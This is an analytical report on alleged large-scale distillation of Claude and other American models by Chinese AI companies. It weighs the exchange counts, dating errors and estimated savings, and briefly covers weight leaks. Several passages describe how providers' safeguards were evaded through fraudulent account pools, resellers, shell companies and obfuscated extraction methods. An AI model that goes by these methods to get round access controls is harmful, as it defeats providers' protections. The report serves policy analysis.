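OpenAI first made its suspicions public in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app. OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies it investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

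A year later, on February 12, 2026, OpenAI took the complaint to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China in a letter it also made public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, and that DeepSeek was using the results to train R1's successor.

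During peer review for *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers had already told the referees that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They conceded that the base model's training data included whatever AI-written text was already on the web. It is DeepSeek's word against OpenAI's, although R1-Zero's results make it plausible that R1 didn't need reasoning traces from a rival's model. The denial also doesn't cover models DeepSeek trained later.

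### Anthropic's figures for three companies

On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of such accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | What tied the traffic to the company |
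| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, using and coordinating tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

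Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its disclosure doesn't name those companies or include any logs or account records that an outsider could check.

The evidence on MiniMax includes behaviour as well as metadata. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A copier would switch to get the best available teacher, although ordinary customers also switch to better models.

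DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 percent of the total, but its 150,000 exchanges are almost three times the size of Alpaca's training set and 150 times the size of s1's, so the count alone is a poor guide to how much DeepSeek could have gained. In some of the exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria instead of writing answers to imitate. The grades were meant to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues found a teacher's judgments nearly useless when the student was weak, but DeepSeek's models are much stronger than the student in that experiment.

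The disclosure met with scepticism. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This has no bearing on whether the traffic existed, though the charge of hypocrisy may be fair.

Google also reported an attack that month, with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the legal site Lawfare.

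### Two counts of Alibaba's traffic

On April 23, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios released a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He said that it let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he also said the copiers can't replicate the full capabilities of the originals.

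In a letter to two senators dated June 10, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5. The targets included multi-step reasoning, software engineering and long-running tasks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

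According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the letter also said that the campaign came after the Kratsios memo. By Anthropic's dates, the campaign began the day before the memo, though nearly all of it came after.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than five times the count in the June letter. Its chapter on distillation doesn't mention the letter, so readers have to infer from the dates how the two counts are related.

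The two periods share the 36 days from May 1 to June 5, which make up 80 percent of the period in the letter. Adding the two counts gives 180 million, but that includes the requests from those 36 days twice. If Alibaba's requests were spread evenly over the letter's period, about 23 million of the 28.8 million fell in the overlap, and the total from April 22 to the end of July is about 157 million.

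On the same assumption, the other 128 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after June 5, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 in the first period. The increase is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But some of it may come from better detection, if Anthropic later found accounts it had missed in June.

The account numbers don't fit together as easily. The letter gives a total of almost 25,000. The September report describes two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 accounts, and separately mentions more than 3,500 accounts behind the peak. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the letter counts every account that appeared over six weeks, including those Anthropic had banned, while the later figures count accounts in use at the same time. At the peak, each account would have averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds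 around the clock, which is more than any individual subscriber would type.

### The other campaigns in the September report

The report gives counts for four more companies, but over periods of very different lengths. (Zhipu is the Chinese name of Z.ai.)

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
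| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The five counts total about 190 million. Comparing the totals understates DeepSeek's activity, because it was sending requests at more than half of Alibaba's average rate. At that rate, it would have reached its full February count in about four hours.

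Much of this traffic came from ordinary users who didn't know they were talking to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude.

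A company that relays customers' requests to a stronger model gives the customers better answers and collects realistic questions with strong replies, which are harder to produce artificially. Relaying also makes the exchange counts harder to interpret. DeepSeek allegedly selected users of programming tools, which usually send a new request after every step of a job. One session can therefore produce dozens of exchanges, so 12.1 million exchanges may represent far fewer separate tasks.

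Some exchanges didn't produce training examples. Zhipu had Claude clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says most of them were for this cleanup. Xiaomi also had Claude judge the quality of answers, and Alibaba used it for research on model design and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. These uses aren't distillation, though they might save a developer staff time and failed experiments.

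Anthropic gives no exchange counts for the last two companies. It says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other services. Such purchases don't appear in the buyer's own traffic to Claude, so exchange counts can leave out some distillation.

It accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect users' exchanges. The evidence is that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and hides its connection to MiniMax. That's suggestive, but a company might also hide a reseller just to make money from customers who can't buy access directly.

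### From traffic to training

Anthropic is well placed to count requests because they arrive on its own systems, but attributing them to a company is harder. The February disclosure describes resellers that mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and the September report says some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Assigning whole accounts to Alibaba would have counted other companies' requests as Alibaba's, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the companies' requests.

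The attribution is probably broadly right, since metadata is unlikely to lead to named researchers by accident. The exact totals are less certain. Anthropic is also an interested party. Its June letter asked Congress to penalize the companies it accused and to close gaps in controls on chip exports to China, and it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the same month.

Copiers normally train on the collected answers using their own computers, out of Anthropic's sight. Anthropic nevertheless states that Alibaba used the collected reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may have seen some of this work directly, because several of the accused companies used Claude as a programming assistant. It says that Claude wrote SenseTime's distillation software and launched and monitored training runs. Records of those sessions would be much stronger evidence than a count of requests,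 but Anthropic hasn't published them.

Even with proof that the accused companies trained on Claude's answers, measuring how much the answers helped would require training the same model with and without them. Only those companies have the models and data to do that. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can improve models significantly in the areas the campaigns targeted, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, the companies had enough material to benefit, but how much they benefited would depend on how they filtered it, how good their models already were and what they would have used instead.

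### The agencies' advisory and its dates

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning to developers titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. All of these companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report, as do Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name.

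The overlap between the advisory and Anthropic's report may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on the same records. The advisory also covers other developers' models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

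The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the listed models came out later.

| Model on the list | Release | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
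| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

DeepSeek can't have used GPT-5 to train a model that came out seven months before it. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new models under the V3 name into the autumn. That would explain why they listed Claude 3.7, and perhaps GPT-5 in the case of V3. It wouldn't explain how DeepSeek used GPT-5 before mid-2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

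The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Again, they may have meant a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so distilling it wouldn't require a covert campaign.

Because of these mistakes, the advisory is weak evidence about the original V3 and R1, whose low reported cost started the argument. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o before releasing either model. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from distillation. If DeepSeek did pay for answers from American models, it spent more than the reported figure, but the compute it used to pretrain V3 was the same.

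The advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 also conflicts with Anthropic's account. In a report published the same month, Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The report's distillation chapter mentions attempts on Fable only by Zhipu, which Anthropic says gave up because of the safeguards on cyber tasks. Moonshot might have bought transcripts or reached Fable in a way Anthropic missed, or the agencies might know of cases that Anthropic left out.

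The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a large number of requests shows that a company valued the answers, not what share of its model's ability came from them. A company can collect answers on a huge scale and still spend heavily on its own research, as MiniMax apparently did. The agencies also say that the companies had much shorter development times and lower spending, but they give no figure for the saving.

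### Papers that name the teacher

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In some of them, researchers openly name the American model they used and the Chinese model they trained with its output. The Straits Times published the Reuters article as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

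In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers describe how they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training examples. They improved and graded these examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, another group from the university, working with the food delivery company Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents and trained a smaller model on them.

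These papers show that Chinese developers trained models on answers from American models, which traffic data alone can't establish. The papers describe the practice openly and don't link it to fraudulent accounts. But the only dataset with a stated size has 10,750 examples, fewer than the number of requests Anthropic says Alibaba sent in an average ten minutes of its campaign. A paper on a modest research project can't confirm what Qwen 3.7 was trained on.

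The agencies assessed that the Chinese state likely knew about the campaigns. Reuters found that the government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't tell companies to distill American models. The documents are consistent with the government approving of distillation in general, but they neither confirm nor rule out that officials knew about particular campaigns.

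The clearest admission by a major developer comes from the American company xAI. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged under cross-examination in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Engadget's report of this relies on an announcement by OpenAI, his opponent in the case.

### How the accused have replied

Alibaba has said very little. It didn't immediately respond to Reuters in June, according to Freifeld, or after the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It may have no good answer, or its lawyers may just have advised it not to comment while it was suing the Pentagon over a separate blacklisting.

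*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who attributes the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance and describes distillation as a widely used way of compressing models. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months after the article appeared. He is right that distillation is widely used, as Anthropic agrees, but the accusation concerns fraudulent accounts and breach of contract.

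The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions that Beijing also rejected the agencies' advisory. Chinese officials seem to have been less firm in private. The Straits Times reports that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to one of the Americans, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection of training data.

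The same article cites sources who disagree about how much the copying matters, though none of them offered a measurement. An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

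## Estimates of what the campaigns saved

Only the accused companies could measure how much Claude's answers helped their models, but outsiders can estimate how much text the companies collected and what it cost. Those estimates put some limits on how much the companies could have saved.

### From exchanges to tokens and dollars

The largest unknown is how many tokens an exchange contains. A short chat reply may have fewer than 1,000, while DeepSeek's samples for R1 averaged 5,355. Programming tools often resend much of the earlier work with each request, so their exchanges can be far longer. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026).

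The table applies several of these lengths to Anthropic's counts. The assumed price is $25 per million tokens instead of the $10 used earlier, because the strongest models cost more.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Cost | Share of V3's pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | 16 million | 8,000 | 128 billion | $3.2 million | 0.9% |
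| The same, with Lambert's range | 16 million | 10,000 to 25,000 | 160 to 400 billion | $4 to $10 million | 1.1% to 2.7% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.15 to 1.5 trillion | $4 to $38 million | 1% to 10% |

The copiers may well have paid less. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, and much of a long exchange is text the customer sent. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, citing the think tank ChinaTalk, reports that developers in China can buy Claude tokens for as little as 10 percent of the normal price. That would cut the $3.2 million to $320,000. Some of the accounts may also have had flat-rate subscriptions. Lambert notes that Anthropic didn't confirm whether the February traffic came through its API, its chat app or its programming tool.

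The number of tokens worth training on is also smaller than the total. When a tool resends the same text with every request, the student model learns nothing from the repeats. Lambert adds that most distillation has a model process and refine existing data, which uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. The true total could be higher, though, because the counts include only traffic that Anthropic detected.

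The Washington think tank CNAS uses Lambert's range of 150 to 400 billion tokens in *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), not to be confused with the Frontier Model Forum's brief of the same name. CNAS writes that even divided among the three companies, the tokens exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". It puts that set at 6.4 billion tokens, somewhat above the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek's figures imply. A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times CNAS's estimate of the set, so "an order of magnitude" would be closer. The companies' shares were also very unequal. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 3.75 billion tokens, less than either estimate of R1's set.

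### What the same money would buy

The February campaigns collected 128 billion tokens, which is far too little text to replace pretraining but a lot for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. Alibaba's traffic might have been large enough to matter in pretraining too. Training a model of V3's size on 1.5 trillion tokens would take a tenth of V3's pretraining compute.

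Copied answers cost much less than human work. An exchange of 8,000 tokens costs 20 cents at the assumed price. If an expert charges $20 for a worked solution, copying saves money as long as more than one exchange in a hundred is as useful as the expert's solution. Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, suspected in June 2026 that this price difference is why Chinese developers prefer to learn from models, as Zyphra also does. He describes American developers as distilling from humans, because they pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for experts' written reasoning.

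The blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, reports that China has no full-fledged data industry of this kind. One Chinese team had tried local vendors and found their data too poor to use. The author expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to need distillation more than developers inside large groups such as Alibaba, which can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later claim that Alibaba ran by far the largest campaign does not fit this expectation well, though a company can send many requests without needing the answers. Millidge and Interconnected's author both think China could build its own data industry if it had to, so distillation would be saving these companies money and some time.

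The answers look expensive compared with renting chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes, $3.2 million would rent 1.6 million chip-hours, which is 11 times what DeepSeek reports for turning V3's base model into R1 and 60 percent of what it reports for V3's pretraining. A company that could rent unlimited chips at that price would need a good reason to buy answers instead.

Lambert's explanation is that Chinese developers can't buy as many chips as they can afford, so paying for an API is one of the few other ways to get more compute. But generating the answers takes little compute. If Claude used as many weights per token as V3, writing 128 billion tokens would take 9.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.3 percent of V3's pretraining compute. With ten times as many weights, it would take 3 percent. The copiers must have valued the quality of the answers much more than the chip time they saved.

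CNAS argues that if distillation weren't paying off for these companies, it would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is reasonable, but the benefit could have been small. At 8,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $2.6 million, less than 2 percent of the $141 million that Denain and Wu estimate for a year of its research compute. MiniMax would have had reason to buy the answers even if they made its research only slightly more productive.

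### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The same arithmetic helps with the dispute over the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reports for V3. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the American agencies complain that this figure leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek acquired through distillation.

If the omitted cost is the price DeepSeek paid for the data, it is probably small. At $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens costs $25,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy about 223 billion tokens to double V3's reported cost, which is at least 35 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set.

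The agencies may instead mean what the data would have cost to produce without an American model. That could be much more, such as the $16 million estimated earlier for having people write 800,000 samples. But a company doesn't normally list money it saved among its costs.

The earlier research and experiments probably matter more. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* points out that DeepSeek openly excluded them. By the earlier estimate, including them would bring V3's total cost to between $25 million and $58 million. So the agencies are right that $5.6 million is a poor measure of what it costs to develop such a model, but missing data purchases are unlikely to be the main reason.

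### Can copied answers replace reinforcement learning?

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have quantified the saving. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic again referred only to "a fraction of the development time and cost".

The saving might be large, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026), because American developers now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers can pick up some of the resulting skills without repeating the work. A developer that uses half its compute for this work would save 50 percent of its total if copied answers replaced all of the work, and 2.5 percent if they replaced a twentieth of it.

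Millidge's argument points toward the lower figure. During reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and he says another model's text is harmful at that stage. He says developers use copied answers earlier, to make the model good enough to solve some of the problems, and that the large gains come afterwards. Developers can also prepare the model without a teacher by having it attempt each problem many times and training it on the best attempts, which he calls "a bit inefficient in compute". R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's traces. Millidge thinks developers struggle more with other problems, such as building varied practice tasks and graders the model can't cheat.

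How inefficient this is depends on how often the model succeeds. By the rough estimate given earlier, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 1,600 times as much compute to find the same number of solutions as one that succeeds 15.6 percent of the time. Millidge is therefore probably right about competition mathematics, where V3's base model already solved a fair share of the problems. But a teacher could save an enormous amount of compute on problems that the copier's model almost never solves.

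This fits Lambert's view that copied answers help most in fields that are new to a company. In February he called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the hundreds of billions of tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve their post-training, though he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in it. A large number of answers doesn't guarantee an improvement, because researchers have often seen a student model get worse after learning from an unsuitable teacher model.

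By August, Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important because reinforcement learning now contributes more of a model's final performance. The Hindustan Times draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. As reinforcement learning grows, copying saves more compute if copied answers can replace it, but a smaller share of the total compute if they only prepare a model for it. Lambert and Millidge have both trained models on other models' output, so they know the practice well but have some reason to defend it.

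Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been Kimi K3's teacher, which is a reason to doubt the agencies' claim about Kimi K3.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks nobody yet knows how much distillation contributes. It might substantially improve models close to the frontier, or it might mostly benefit smaller ones. He points out that DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models, though it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax. This argument is weaker than when he made it in July, because Anthropic has since reported a much larger DeepSeek campaign. Anthropic also can't count what DeepSeek may have collected from other companies' models. But DeepSeek released V3 and R1 well over a year before the larger campaign.

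### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saving

Epoch AI gave a more specific estimate in April 2026, in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It guesses that distillation lets a company get very close to the frontier across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy, and bases the guess on a few examples:

- After distillation from R1, the Qwen2.5 students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was several orders of magnitude.
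- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so Epoch AI treats six as an upper bound.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by their speed. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

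A saving of several times is more than copied answers could achieve by replacing post-training alone, unless post-training takes most of the compute. It is possible because a distilled model can be smaller than an ordinary model with the same score, and a smaller model takes less compute to pretrain. The size of the saving then depends on how much ability a small student keeps. Epoch AI gives these scores for R1 and some of its students:

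| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, which is harder, so MATH alone overstates how well the student can replace the larger model. On GPQA Diamond, which has four choices per question, the student scores 33.8 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

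None of Epoch AI's examples isolates the benefit of training on a rival's answers. The R1 students learned to reason at length, and reinforcement learning without a teacher might have produced some of the same gain. OpenAI distilled its own models, with full access to their weights. The examples also measure three different things (pretraining compute, tokens and weights), and Epoch AI admits that it isn't clear how these translate into a compute saving. The R1 evidence is more relevant than Epoch AI suggests in one respect. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the students had access to the teacher's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on text, which an API customer could also do.

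### The gap between American and Chinese models

The savings can also be estimated from how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Hindustan Times cites researchers who put the lag at three to six months. It also cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the lag could almost double without distillation. If he is right, distillation saves Chinese developers nearly three to six months, but this is one expert's judgment, and nobody has observed what the lag would be without distillation.

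*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), from SCSP, another Washington think tank, presents the exchange counts alongside the ECI. It adds Anthropic's February and June totals to get at least 44.8 million exchanges. Reading values off a chart, it estimates that the gap was about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158.

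SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation", and the dates support this caution. Most of the narrowing happened before January 2025, while the agencies date the distillation campaigns to "at least late 2024" and all of Anthropic's counts come from 2026 disclosures. The gap grew during 2025, when the agencies say the campaigns were under way. This isn't the pattern one would expect if distillation had been the main cause of the narrowing. Distillation may still have helped, since earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have grown more without the campaigns.

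Comparing how much compute different models took has similar problems. Epoch AI's data include these estimates:

| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 138.7 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 141.8 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
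| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 139.6 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, and the agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models DeepSeek copied, but distillation isn't needed to explain the eightfold difference. The original R1, with the same estimated compute, had come within about two points of Claude 3.7 a month before Claude 3.7 was on sale. OpenAI later reached a similar score with only slightly more compute than DeepSeek and without needing a rival's answers, though it may have distilled its own models. xAI used almost 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek for about the same score, so the compute used to reach similar scores varies widely even among American companies.

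Factors other than distillation could also explain Chinese developers' progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that these developers had made advances in efficient engineering, for example by storing weights in fewer bits. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased practice environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models for research. They think distillation plausibly has a significant influence, but a gap in months can't show how much each factor contributed.

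### Compute saved and time saved

Khan's estimate is in months and Epoch AI's is in compute, and neither converts easily into the other. If copied answers had replaced all the training that turned V3's base model into R1, they would have saved 147,000 chip-hours, or about three days on a cluster of 2,048 chips like V3's. Working out how to do that training surely took DeepSeek much longer. An attacker that skips some of the research may therefore save months of work but very little compute in the final run, though it would also save the compute that the skipped experiments would have used.

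A developer with plenty of chips can also save time by running more experiments at once, though this doesn't save compute. A company short of chips can't do this, so each experiment it avoids shortens the wait for the next one. The same answers could therefore save a Chinese developer more months than they would save an American one.

Distillation adds its own delays, because a copier has to wait until the teacher is available and then collect its answers. Collecting them took 45 days in the Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter. Interconnected concludes that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. Lambert disagrees, recalling that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He thinks this lead came largely from distilling Opus well. If he is right, a student can pass its teacher, but it helps to have the teacher's weights and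 to start before the teacher is released.

### Training the same model with and without the answers

CNAS agrees that only matched training runs would measure the effect directly, and that outsiders lack the models and data to do them. It estimates that even with the models and data, runs large enough to isolate how much the answers contributed would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A smaller version of this experiment could cost much less. DeepSeek has published V3's base model, so researchers could give two copies the same reinforcement learning and train only one of them on a commercial model's answers first. The two runs would cost about $600,000 at the cost DeepSeek reports for R1, and 4.3 billion tokens of answers would add about $108,000. The commercial model's owner would have to agree, and the result might not apply to newer models with far more post-training.

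To measure compute rather than just a difference in scores, the researchers would have to keep training the copy without answers until it caught up. If C₀(s) is the compute that this copy needs to reach a score s, and C₁(s) is the compute that the other copy needs, then

compute saved at score s = C₀(s) − C₁(s)

If Millidge is right, the copy trained without the answers should catch up fairly quickly once reinforcement learning starts. If copied answers instead replace reinforcement learning, that copy should need far more compute to catch up, or never do so. The researchers would need to test several skills separately because, on Lambert's account, copying saves a lot of compute on some skills and almost none on others.

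The published results that commentators cite fall short of this. Hindustan Times mentions a small DeepSeek model that went from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a stronger one. This compares one model before and after distillation, so it can't show what the same effort would have achieved without a teacher. CNAS cites only "limited measurements" by Epoch AI and calls for controlled experiments. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate, and to check whether free open-weight models could provide the same improvement. Neither CNAS nor Sokhansanj cites a matched run on a model from any of the accused companies.

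## Stolen weights: known cases and protection

Stealing weights saves an attacker more compute than copying answers does, but there are far fewer known thefts than known copying campaigns. Reuters reported in October 2026 that few cases of theft are known. RAND counted one leaked leading model, "and arguably two", in its 2024 report on securing weights. In both cases, the developer had shared the weights with others, and someone with access passed them on.

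The first was Meta's LLaMA, which someone posted online in early March 2023. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the first author of RAND's report, covers both leaks. Nevo said Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. The second leak, in January 2024, was Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral that was similar to Mistral Medium, which the company sold through its API. Someone uploaded the file anonymously to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer. He didn't seem very upset, and suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

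People put LLaMA's weights to use quickly. Stanford's Alpaca came out in the same month as the leak, and Gudibande and colleagues had built their ChatGPT imitators from two sizes of LLaMA by May. But researchers could also get the weights from Meta, so these projects show how fast someone can build on a model but are weak evidence of what the leak added. The leak saved almost no compute for anyone who could have gotten LLaMA by asking. Miqu probably saved its users more, because Mistral's published models were weaker.

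We can learn little from either leak about theft from a company that is trying to keep its weights secret. A state that stole a model and ran it privately might leave no public trace. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the short list of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare.

### Running a stolen model

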